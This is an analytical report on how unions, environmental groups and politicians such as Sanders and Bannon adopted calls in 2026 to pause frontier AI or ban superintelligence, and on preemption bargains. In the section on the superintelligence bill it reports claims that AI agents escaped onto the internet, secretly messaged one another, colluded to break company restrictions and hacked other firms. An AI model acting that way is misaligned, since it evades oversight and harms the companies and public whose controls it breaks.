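Of the unions that signed, the AFT has since gone furthest. Its work on AI had been mostly about schools. It runs an academy with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers to use AI, and its president, Randi Weingarten, has campaigned to limit screens and protect children's data. On 8 September 2026 the union and Microsoft announced a privacy and safety standard for AI in schools, after what the AFT (2026) called "months of intense negotiations". The World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026), a hostile article from the far left, objects that Microsoft also pays for the academy.

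AFT president Randi Weingarten's language changed in September 2026. On 15 September she appeared at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, and five days later the AFT's *AI safety must be the priority* (2026) included her demand that officials make safety as important as innovation. She said warnings that rogue AI could extinguish humanity "are no longer the stuff of science fiction", according to VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*.

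On 1 December, Weingarten (2026) called in *We Must Keep Humans in Control* for an immediate pause on developing and deploying frontier systems "that pose potentially catastrophic or existential risks" until enforceable, independently verified safeguards are in place. She also wants to prohibit recursive self-improvement. Both are frontier demands, and the pause goes beyond the Declaration, which would delay only superintelligence and systems that might not be controllable. The pause's reach would depend largely on who decides which systems pose such risks, since every company will argue that its own do not.

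The AFT's president has adopted a frontier demand in words, but it is much less clear whether the union will put effort into it. Weingarten made the call in her own name ("I am calling") in her newsletter, which takes very little work for an organization with 1.875 million members. So far the union's negotiators have worked on the deal with Microsoft, and in its September letter to the Treasury (AFT 2026), the union asked for an investigation of the AI industry's debts because of the danger to members' pensions. If the pause becomes a union priority, that should show up during 2027 in lobbying reports, votes by the union's governing bodies, or the questions it asks candidates.

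The call is more credible because the companies that a pause would stop include OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the union's partners in the academy. Weingarten wrote that she was not proposing to walk away from companies that accept binding safeguards, which may be how she hopes to keep both the partners and the demand. The school standard suggests how she might settle a conflict between the two. It lets companies into classrooms if they accept binding commitments that an independent body certifies, and her conditions for ending the pause are similar.

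### Electricians and office workers

According to *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026), Weingarten said over the summer that the AFT does not support a national data-center moratorium, although she had appeared at the event where Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill for one. A moratorium is harder for a union to support than a pause on frontier AI, even though it would restrict frontier AI less, because members of other unions build the data centers.

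Excluding data centers, private nonresidential construction spending in June 2026 was nearly 8 per cent lower than a year earlier, Mills Rodrigo reports. Spending on data centers reached a record $6.5 billion in July. Contractors estimate that about a third of data-center construction work is unionized, three times the rate for construction as a whole, according to Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026). In Northern Virginia, Local 26 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers has taken on hundreds of apprentices.

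The building trades have defended data-center construction. In May the electricians' union urged its members to lobby Congress against any ban on it. North America's Building Trades Unions, an alliance of 14 construction unions, announced a training partnership with OpenAI in March and a labor agreement in April to build a campus in Michigan for OpenAI and Oracle, where about 700 union members were soon working. Bomey (2026) reported in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* that by the end of October, electricians and plumbers had joined OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone in a new alliance to fight moratoriums.

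Office workers' unions see data centers differently. When Don Slaiman of Local 26 defended data centers in the *New York Times* in August, Tyler Turner, the president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, replied in the *Guardian* that labor must unite against building them because of the technology they make possible. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) also describes disputes within unions, where members object to their leaders' embrace of AI.

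The AFL-CIO has to keep all these unions in one federation, and Mills Rodrigo finds its leaders reluctant to side with the seven in ten Americans who oppose data centers near their homes. Instead, the AFL-CIO presses state legislatures to stop employers from using AI to spy on workers and to require human oversight when AI makes health care decisions, which no affiliate has much reason to oppose. The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, want a human "safety operator" in every autonomous truck and robotaxi. SEIU, a service workers' union, signed a June letter to Congress against overriding state AI laws, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). All of these demands concern existing AI products or the states' power to regulate them.

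Electricians gain from data-center construction now, while most of the jobs that AI may eliminate belong to other people. Their position resembles that of the New York landowners who hoped to lease their land for fracking. Arthur Wheaton, who directs labor studies at Cornell's Buffalo office, told Bomey, "You aren't going to get all the unions to agree."

No American union seems to have openly rejected a pause on frontier AI or a ban on superintelligence, but this is weak evidence of support. The building trades have had no need to fight a pause that looks remote, and a union president can call for one without putting any electrician out of work. If a pause came close to passing, OpenAI could point out to its new partners that a lab barred from training larger models would build fewer data centers. Weingarten would then face the same argument over frontier AI that she has avoided over data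 centers.

### The coalition against data centers

Residents who oppose data centers now have a national organization, the Stop Data Centers Coalition. It held its launch event on 11 June 2026, six months after Food & Water Watch led more than 200 groups in asking Congress for a moratorium. More than 500 organizations, including health, faith, environmental and labor groups, had joined the call for a nationwide halt, according to Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech’s AI Data Centers* (2026). Food & Water Watch sits on the coordinating committee with, among others, the Indiana group Citizens Action Coalition, the North Carolina Environmental Justice Network, and Third Act, a network of older activists.

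The coalition, whose slogan is "No New Data Centers!", cites electricity rates, water, the climate and the disruption of communities. It supports state moratoriums and the federal AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March. Its launch statement includes nothing about what companies may train in existing data centers.

The politicians and the coalition explain the same bill differently. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, presents it as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". The form letter for supporters in Food & Water Watch's *Congress* mentions water, energy bills, the climate and the "fabric of our communities". Like Haydu's pure-food campaigners, the two groups can work together for different reasons, at least as long as the bill stays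 as it is. If Congress offered cheap power and clean water in return for letting construction resume, that would address the residents' concerns but not Sanders's.

The coalition has stayed focused on data centers through the autumn. In November, more than 160 groups led by Food & Water Watch asked Congress to keep AI data centers off federal land and to reject a Senate bill on permits, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *More than 160 groups urge Congress to bar AI data centers* (2026).

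### Food & Water Watch and the brakes

Food & Water Watch has gone further than the coalition it helps to lead. In April 2026, OpenAI published proposals for managing AI's effects on society. Food & Water Watch's policy director, Mitch Jones, dismissed them, and the group's *OpenAI Releases Policy Guide to “Keep People First”* (2026) called for an immediate end to the industry's "sudden explosive growth". In September the group asked supporters to write to Congress in support of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator has set safety rules.

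Food & Water Watch's reasons had changed too. Its letter *Ban Artificial Superintelligence* opens with AI scientists' warnings of a greater than 10 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity, and asks Congress to "put the brakes on advanced AI" until there are adequate safety mechanisms. The letter mentions data centers only once, as an example of the industry's recklessness. An environmental group founded to protect food and water was asking its supporters to lobby against human extinction, and had adopted a frontier demand, in words, about as fully as PauseAI could have hoped.

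On 13 November the group returned to the subject with an article it filed under "Data Centers", *It's Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI*. Schlosberg and Jones (2026) cite threats to "our economy, democracy, and our planet", name Anthropic as one of the companies responsible, and want political leaders to take charge. These reasons are broader than September's and closer to what a member who joined out of concern about water might expect to read.

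The rest of Food & Water Watch's work looks much as it did in the summer. On 30 November, DiFelice (2026), in *Food & Water Watch's Promise to You*, described the group as "advocating for a moratorium on AI data centers" and said it would not use generative AI in its own writing. In a fundraising banner above the article, the group told readers that the fight against data centers was working and that their gifts would be matched fourfold. Donors are therefore paying for the data-center campaign and will expect it to continue.

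The superintelligence letter probably took little work as well. Its last sentence, urging "an immediate halt to this rapidly increasing threat", is the same as in the group's letter on data centers except for the name of the bill. Reusing a form letter is sensible, and thousands of such letters can matter to a member of Congress. But the group has built a coalition of 500 organizations for its data-center demand, while its publicly visible work on superintelligence consists of a web page and an article.

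The group has not yet had to choose between the moratorium and the superintelligence ban. They are in separate bills, Congress has passed neither, and a supporter can send letters for both in five minutes. It is unclear what the group would give up to get one of them passed, though its fundraising gives some indication.

Smaller groups have tried combining the two demands. Resistbot's *No More Blank Checks for AI*, a petition started in October by a group called Action Now, asks members of Congress to support both bills. It begins with electric bills, water and disappearing entry-level jobs, and near the end turns to AI that humans cannot control. It had 86 signatures, which reflects how few people saw it more than the appeal of combining the demands. *Beyond a moratorium* (2026), published by Resilience, a program of the environmental Post Carbon Institute, proposes a "Limits to AI Act"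 to contain the threats AI poses to "humanity and the natural world".

### Did the extinction-focused groups change?

The Future of Life Institute has made the clearest move toward present harms. In February 2026 it launched Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign with a budget of up to $8 million, in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. The ads are for people who are "already feeling AI's impact". In March, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with the institute on training for crisis counselors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. When the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, introduced the Declaration, he spoke of harmed children, lost jobs and the power of a few billionaires, and did not mention extinction.

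The Future of Life Institute still states its frontier demand. In June, after Anthropic warned about self-improving AI, the institute's *Anthropic warns of AI self-improvement risks, considers a pause* (2026) referred to "a runaway to superintelligence that could threaten our shared human future". The institute also got the prohibition into a text that 313 organizations have signed. The $8 million could look like the start of absorption, since counselor training in Florida will not delay any laboratory's next model. But the institute has not published what it spends on superintelligence, so the figure can't show what share of its work has moved. An institute with more than 35 full-time staff can run a child-safety campaign alongside a frontier campaign more easily than a group as small as PauseAI UK can.

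PauseAI's demand had not changed by the summer. In *Anthropic calls for an AI pause over safety concerns*, the group welcomed the company's warning and asked for a global treaty that includes China. In its proposal to governments, Stop AI gives both mass job loss and extinction as reasons for the same demand, a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence. ControlAI had moved in the other direction, from deepfakes to superintelligence, before any of these coalitions existed.

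### The alarm of autumn 2026

Frontier demands spread among present-harm groups in the autumn of 2026, when many other people were also adopting them. In July, more than 1,300 employees of the leading laboratories had signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta then admitted that their systems had escaped control and hacked other companies, according to Sanders's office in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. In early September, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning. By mid-September, Ruwitch and Martínez (2026) were reporting on NPR, in *AI industry leaders call for development to slow down*, that the industry's leaders seemed ready to slow down.

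By then, a union president or environmental group took little political risk in supporting a pause. Common Dreams reported that more than two-thirds of likely voters in a September poll agreed with the Sanders and Casar proposal. At least one Senate candidate decided that his July plan for a regulator no longer went far enough.

It is hard to credit the coalitions with much of the change. The estimate of extinction risk that Food & Water Watch gave its supporters was not new. Fortune notes that in a 2022 survey the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5 per cent, or 10 per cent when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. Extinction-focused groups had repeated such figures for years, yet the anti-data-center coalition launched in June 2026 without using them. The speakers and the recent events were new. Food & Water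 Watch's letter quotes an Anthropic scientist and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, but no campaign group. Sanders may have mattered more than any of the campaigners, since he offered Food & Water Watch a second bill six months after it began working for his first.

The timing of the AFT's move fits this explanation less well. Weingarten called for a pause on 1 December, more than ten weeks after the worst of the alarm, when a statement would have drawn far less attention than in September. Her proposed ban on self-improving AI is also in the Declaration that her union signed in March. News of the incidents probably persuaded her that the danger was real, and the Declaration may have supplied some of her demands.

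## What do populist politicians do with the combined cause?

Food & Water Watch asked its supporters to help ban superintelligence because two politicians had offered it a bill to support. One of them, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, is a populist who presents politics as a conflict between working people and a wealthy few, and by then he had spent about a year fitting AI into that conflict. Steve Bannon, once President Trump's White House strategist, does much the same on the right. Politicians like these can carry a demand about frontier AI to millions of people whom PauseAI will never reach, but they also choose which parts of the cause go into a bill.

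### From lost jobs to a data-center moratorium

Sanders began with jobs. His office warned in an October 2025 report that AI could eliminate nearly 100 million of them in the United States. The office's announcement, *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, lists remedies including a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, a "robot tax" on corporations that replace workers with machines, and seats for workers on company boards. None of these would limit what AI labs may train. Sanders also cited job losses when he called for a halt to new data centers, and The Independent quoted him asking how people without work would feed their families.

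Early in 2026 he heard the case that AI could cause human extinction from people who believe it. Gambino's *‘Slow this thing down’*, in the Guardian, reports that in February he met industry leaders in California and told a Stanford audience that he wanted to "slow this thing down". In the same period he met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and appeared in a viral video about superhuman AI with Jeffrey Ladish, a safety researcher. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes Ladish as part of a recent effort by some in AI safety to convince the public that superintelligence could end civilization.

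On 25 March Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act. They gave different reasons for it in a press release from Sanders's office. Ocasio-Cortez listed immigration agents' use of AI to watch Americans, sexual deepfakes of women and children, and higher electric bills. Sanders talked about billionaires making decisions that would reshape the economy, democracy and "the future of humanity".

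The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* opens with two lists, mostly of quotations from famous people. Six of the ten entries in the first list are about AI or robots taking jobs. Only one gives odds of extinction, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will "wipe us out". The second list contains calls for regulation or a pause, including the 2023 pause letter and the later call to prohibit superintelligence.

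The binding part of the bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers, but it contains neither a training pause nor a superintelligence ban. The construction halt would last until Congress passed laws that meet a long set of conditions. Federal officials would have to approve AI products before release, after checking that they did not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or humanity's future. Workers would have to share in the gains, through policies that prevent job losses and spread the companies' wealth. New data centers could not raise anyone's electricity bill, worsen climate change or take government subsidies, and they would need local consent and union labor.

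Federal approval is the only one of these conditions that deals with the models themselves, and it would apply only at release. The ban on upgrades may matter more because it covers existing data centers. It might stop a laboratory from installing newer chips in its own buildings, though the bill does not define "upgrading". The conditions are also weaker than they look, because a later Congress could repeal the moratorium in return for cheaper electricity alone.

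News coverage described the bill even more narrowly. The Associated Press report by Daly (2026), *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, introduced it as a pause until the country had safeguards for workers, consumers and the environment. That description left out the bill's connection to human survival. Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June with nine Democratic co-sponsors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

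### From the moratorium to a superintelligence ban

For a while Sanders made the arguments about job loss and extinction to different audiences. In April he held a press conference with the leaders of the AFL-CIO, the autoworkers' union and the two big teachers' unions, where he asked how anyone could throw millions of people out of work without a plan, according to Shapero in *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*. The same month he hosted a panel called "The Existential Threat of AI", with speakers including Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. David Krueger, an AI researcher on the panel, wrote in *On today's panel with Bernie Sanders* that hearing the senator talk "loudly, CLEARLY, publicly" about human extinction had confirmed his belief that Sanders was a man of principle.

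In June, Sanders proposed a sovereign wealth fund, a public investment fund that would collect a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies and pay Americans about $1,000 a year. The fund fits poorly with a pause, because every household that receives a yearly check from AI companies' shares has a reason to dislike a law that stops those companies from training better models. Revenue from California's carbon market similarly gave justice groups that were unhappy with it a stake in that market.

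The demand for a pause became explicit in August. Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, telling them to stop building machines that humans cannot control, or he and his colleagues would introduce legislation to pause AI development, according to Washington Examiner's *Sanders warns of AI disaster and calls for nationwide pause on development* (2026). On 3 September he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Walker (2026), in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, called Sanders the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban.

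The case for this bill was very different from the one in March. The September announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office describes how more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet on their own, sent one another tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The announcement also warns of new bioweapons and of "oligarchs", but neither it nor the two-page summary of the bill mentions jobs.

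*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence more broadly than most people do. It covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, any system that could easily be modified to do so, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching human performance is a lower bar than exceeding it at nearly everything. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence. Taken literally, the ban might cover products already on sale, which would bring it close to what Stop AI wants.

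The pause in the bill is much less strict and would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. After that, companies would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. A department with lenient leaders could end the pause in a year, probably much sooner than PauseAI wants. But individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means that a court dissolves them.

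Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

On 2 December Sanders made both sets of arguments in a Senate speech that declared AI a national emergency. The declaration had no legal force, because only the president can formally declare one. He began with the economy and said AI also threatened privacy, democracy and children's emotional well-being. He then told senators he was "increasingly terrified" of AI that is smarter than humans (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

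| Text | Grievances other than extinction | Proposal for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs report, October 2025 | Jobs, pay, union rights | None |
| Moratorium bill, March 2026 | Jobs, shared wealth, electric bills, climate, local consent, privacy, civil rights | Federal approval before release; no new or upgraded data centers until then |
| Superintelligence bill, September 2026 | Hacking, bioweapons, the power of a few billionaires | Permanent ban on superintelligence; temporary pause on advanced AI |
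| Senate speech, December 2026 | Jobs, privacy, democracy, children, cyberattacks | The same ban and pause |

### Did workers' fears carry the ban?

Workers' fears brought Sanders to the subject of AI and gave the moratorium bill most of its content, but when he announced the superintelligence ban bill after the summer's incidents, he argued from loss of control and left jobs out. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 15 September, at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, he called for a ban and also said AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs. But if he had thought a ban could win only by appealing to job losses, he would probably have mentioned them in the bill's announcement, two months before the midterm elections.

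The December speech, though, came close to using votes against data centers as evidence of support for limits on AI training. Sanders cited the midterms, in which voters approved 46 of 47 measures restricting data centers by Newsweek's count, and told Congress this was "an unmistakable message". The votes showed clear opposition to data centers, but they don't show whether a voter in Pennsylvania or North Dakota who wants a quieter township also wants to restrict what OpenAI may train. Better evidence was available in a Politico poll, cited by Giella, in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

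Sanders gave the extinction-focused groups nearly everything they could have asked of him, and he gave the unions less. The moratorium bill would have made Congress protect workers before construction could resume, but the superintelligence bill has no such condition. Sanders has kept the wealth fund and his other labor proposals, but he has put them in separate bills, so Congress could pass one without another. If goal displacement is a danger here, it threatens the present-harm side too.

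Some AI ethics advocates think the damage went further. In May the linguist Emily Bender, a co-author of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, and the sociologist Alex Hanna devoted an episode of their podcast, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, to the April panel. They present the panel as a stage in Sanders's "descent into doomerism" (Bender and Hanna, 2026). He was still talking about jobs and surveillance as of December, which weakens the charge. The better complaint is about the laws he writes, since the September bill would do nothing for someone refused a loan by biased software.

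### September and the Pro-Human Assembly

Sanders was lucky in his timing. That month Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had earlier worked for OpenAI, quit Anthropic over safety fears and issued a public warning. On the weekend of 12–13 September, several of the industry's most powerful leaders endorsed a slower pace of development. President Trump resisted calls for more oversight, which put him at odds with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

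Two days after that weekend, the Future of Life Institute hosted the Pro-Human Assembly in a hotel a few blocks from the White House. Several hundred invited guests attended, and C-SPAN broadcast it live. The institute had built the Declaration's coalition from organizations, and now it put politicians on stage with them. The program included Sanders, Casar, Bannon, Republican senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut. Chip Roy, a leader of the conservative House Freedom Caucus, told the audience that God had given humans dominion over the planet. Coxon also attended, as did Randi Weingarten of the teachers' union, the president of the AFL-CIO, a Catholic archbishop and two film actors.

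Sanders and Bannon both oppose people they call "oligarchs", but they proposed very different remedies. Sanders asked Trump to use his summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to negotiate a treaty that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon said Congress would take too long to pass a law slowing AI down and "this is going to have to be executive action". He also wanted to cut China off from American-made chips, according to Stan.

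Sanders also wants export controls, but the moratorium bill would bar sales of AI hardware only to countries without comparable safety, labor and environmental laws, so China could regain access by passing such laws. An unconditional cut-off gives China no reason to sign a treaty. The threat of one might still make China more willing to negotiate, but Bannon presented the cut-off as something the United States must do, not as something to bargain with.

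Other speakers wanted things that had little to do with frontier models. *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026) reports that Weingarten pointed to her union's agreement with Microsoft on student data as the kind of solution that appears when Congress does nothing. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, wanted Congress to protect children from both social media and AI, and said parents would not accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good child-safety law.

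The Assembly did produce some joint work. It launched a coalition of more than 50 organizations aimed at the state legislative sessions that begin in January, and a "freeze AI" campaign with a national walkout on 20 October. State legislatures can restrict chatbots and data centers, and California has already regulated frontier developers, but no state can sign a treaty with China. A coalition focused on state legislatures will probably work mostly on the lower and middle rungs of the ladder of demands.

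The day after the Assembly, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat best known for fighting banks, backed a pause on advanced AI. She had many other reasons to do so that week, so her support can't be credited to the Assembly.

### The right's version of the cause

Bannon's record on the frontier demand is better than his critics might expect. Before the Assembly, he had signed the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence, and at the Assembly he asked the president to slow AI down. His request was worded as a frontier demand, but he gave no details that would let anyone check whether the president had met it.

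Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has done more of the legislative work. In September 2025 he and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would forbid companies to release their most advanced models unless they took part in a federal testing program. The program would test for signs that people could lose control of a system. That autumn he also co-sponsored a bill to keep AI companions away from minors and another to make companies report layoffs caused by AI. Hawley had taken up catastrophe, children and jobs in separate bills before Sanders wrote an AI bill of comparable scope. His bill on advanced models would require testing but would not impose a pause.

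Blackburn's main cause in this area is children's online safety, and she and Blumenthal wrote the Kids Online Safety Act. Her appearance at the Assembly doesn't commit her to a pause, just as signing the Declaration didn't commit Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman to a ban.

Humans First is harder to place. It is conservative-led and campaigns for stronger limits on AI, but it also employs Alex McCoy to build support on the left. Amy Kremer, who runs it, also led Women for America First, which organized the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021 that preceded the attack on the Capitol. In autumn 2026, Humans First ran a 35-stop "Data Center Revolt" bus tour. In October it published an "America First AI Policy" platform that proposes export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*).

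Export controls on chips have some connection with a pause, because a treaty would be easier to enforce if few countries could buy the hardware. But they also suit people who want the United States to win a race to superintelligence, and on their own they do not limit American laboratories. Visa restrictions have less connection with a pause. They might slightly slow American laboratories, which hire many researchers from abroad, but those researchers could move to laboratories in other countries. The more obvious appeal of visa restrictions is to voters who already want less immigration.

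Neither proposal amounts to adoption, because neither limits what American laboratories may build. Whether the platform is a new case of displacement depends on what Humans First originally wanted. If it began as an AI safety group, its aim is drifting toward nationalism and data centers, roughly as Leicht predicted a popular movement's would. If it began as a populist group that disliked the AI companies, it has added AI to goals it already had. The hostile newsletter article called Humans First a vehicle for effective altruists, which implies a third possibility, that the group still holds its safety goal and the nationalism is for show. One can tell which is true from what the group asks of Congress in 2027 and whether it would accept tighter chip controls as a substitute for limits on American companies.

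The platform also makes the coalition harder to hold together. Ocasio-Cortez's first complaint about AI in March was that immigration agents were using it to watch people. A campaign that includes both her supporters and a group seeking visa restrictions can agree on data centers, but it will have trouble agreeing on almost anything it says about immigrants. The anti-nuclear activists Steven Barkan studied faced the same kind of choice about how many other issues to link to reactors.

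### Criticism from both sides

The sharpest attack on the Assembly came from the far left. World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026) accuses Sanders and the union leaders of giving political legitimacy to fascists, and says the event was meant to divert popular anger from Trump and the political establishment. It objects that Tegmark, as master of ceremonies, introduced Sanders and Bannon in nearly identical terms. It also points out that billionaires funded the host, the Future of Life Institute. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, gave it about $665 million in cryptocurrency in 2021.

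The article correctly adds that in 2022 the institute offered $100,000 to a foundation set up by a Swedish outlet that promotes antisemitic conspiracy theories. The institute withdrew the offer and never paid the money. Still, the offer was a bad vetting failure, and it gives critics a fair reason to ask how carefully the institute chooses its partners.

Supporters of the alliance answer that they need Republican votes. A formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster. This justifies inviting Blackburn and Roy, who have votes in Congress. It is a weaker reason to invite Bannon and Kremer, who don't, though Bannon can reach Trump's voters in a way Sanders cannot. Sharing a stage also doesn't require agreeing on a program. Sanders did not endorse Bannon's remedies, and the two had already found common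 ground in opposing data centers.

But the critics may still be right that the alliance loses supporters. Some people who might have joined a campaign for a pause will refuse to join one that includes an organizer of the 6 January rally, and a list of 50 organizations doesn't show how many stayed away. An extinction-focused group that expects everyone to die may think the alliance is worth losing these people, but an immigrants' rights group has no reason to agree.

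Critics on the right call the alliance artificial. They say wealthy AI safety donors paid for organizations, events and influencers to make an elite worry look like a popular revolt. This is partly true of the Assembly, which a rich nonprofit planned and hosted, and of the years of work that put people like Ladish in front of cameras. It doesn't fit the opposition to data centers well, since residents were filling township halls without the institute's help. The incidents at OpenAI were also real, whether or not donors wanted them publicized.

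Donors can still influence a politician without inventing the public's fears. The people who explained extinction risk to Sanders came from a small, well-funded field, and nobody within AI safety funded the opposite case as generously. But the AI industry was spending far more on politics. In *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, an op-ed supporting the moratorium, Sanders put the industry's spending to prevent regulation at more than $185 million.

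### The new Congress

The superintelligence bill has been in the Senate Commerce Committee since September and will lapse when the current Congress ends. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). He will have at least some new support, since Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, has backed similar proposals (Curi, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders will declare AI a national emergency*).

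A majority lets Democrats hold votes and summon chief executives to testify, but it does not give them the 60 senators needed to overcome a filibuster. Trump could also veto the bill, and Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. Bannon's route avoids Congress but depends entirely on Trump, who has so far resisted even milder oversight. Neither a pause nor a ban is likely to become law before 2029 unless Trump or many Republicans change their minds.

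Some of the politicians involved may not mind if no bill passes. Candidates for president in 2028 can campaign on AI either way, and by September two likely ones, the governors of Maryland and California, had already put forward plans far milder than Sanders's. Sanders is 85 and has a long history of speeches that did not stop what he opposed. In December 2010 he spoke on the Senate floor for more than eight and a half hours against a tax deal. The speech made him famous, but the deal became law a week later.

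His new position could also pull him back toward present harms. In January he is due to become chair of the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions, where he can call hearings on layoffs, schools and children's health. The superintelligence ban would most likely go back to the Commerce Committee, which he will not chair.

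## Could child-safety law be traded for a federal override of state AI rules?

Sanders and his allies need Republican votes in the Senate, and in return Republican leaders and AI companies most want preemption, a federal law that overrides state AI laws. Since 2025, supporters of preemption have offered protections for children, performers and workers in exchange for it. Such a bargain could split the coalition even if none of its members changed their minds about AI, because Congress could override the state laws that one partner depends on while leaving in place those that the others depend on.

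### Who would gain and who would lose

In June 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn was negotiating such a trade with the White House. According to Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026), the administration would support the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act and age verification requirements in exchange for a federal override of some state AI laws.

Parents would have good reason to accept this trade. The Senate's version of the Kids Online Safety Act would impose a "duty of care" requiring platforms to take reasonable steps against harm from features such as endless scrolling. The Senate passed an earlier version 91 to 3 in 2024, but the House never voted on it. A federal law would also cover children in states that have done nothing, and existing state laws can be weak. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported that technology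 companies were trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products.

The NO FAKES Act would give performers a national right to decide who may make a digital replica of their voice or likeness. It would make people who create replicas without permission liable in some cases and set up a process for taking replicas down, according to the law firm Steptoe (2026). A singer whose cloned voice is available everywhere would gain much more from this than from a right that applies only in her home state.

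Workers have received a smaller offer. A House draft from June 2026 would have made companies disclose AI-related mass layoffs, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Unions seek much of their protection from state legislatures, so they would lose a lot under a broad override. Data-center opponents might lose nothing, since the White House's March 2026 framework would have left state zoning laws for AI infrastructure alone, according to Steptoe.

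Extinction-focused groups would lose the most from this trade. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* found that the June House draft could override three state laws on frontier developers but would not affect laws on companion chatbots. Losing those three laws might be tolerable, since California's, for instance, mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, which puts it on the disclosure rung of the ladder of demands.

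The laws that states might pass next matter more than the ones they already have. On 18 November 2026 California released a report, commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom, recommending that the state be able to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations from January. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) argued that the states might be the best hope for fast action. A cap on self-improvement is a demand about frontier AI, and a broad enough federal override would block it before the legislature could vote.

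An override would also use up advocates' bargaining power. Companies that fear fifty different sets of rules have a reason to accept a strong national one, but they lose that reason once Congress removes the state rules. Opponents of genetically modified food discovered this after the federal labeling law of 2016.

Suppose, for illustration, that a strong children's law has a 10 per cent chance of passing alone and a 60 per cent chance if Congress pairs it with an override of state frontier laws. A group that values the children's law at *V* and the frontier laws at *F* expects 0.1*V* from refusing the trade and 0.6(*V* − *F*) from accepting it. Refusing is better only if *F* is more than about 83 per cent of *V*. For most parents' groups *F* is probably far below that, and for PauseAI it is far above. Refusing still makes sense for the parents if they value the alliance or doubt that Congress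 would deliver the law it promised.

### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate can pass a budget bill with a simple majority, but its rules keep out provisions that have little to do with money. The Senate Commerce Committee therefore rewrote the moratorium so that states would have to comply with it to get federal broadband funding, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*.

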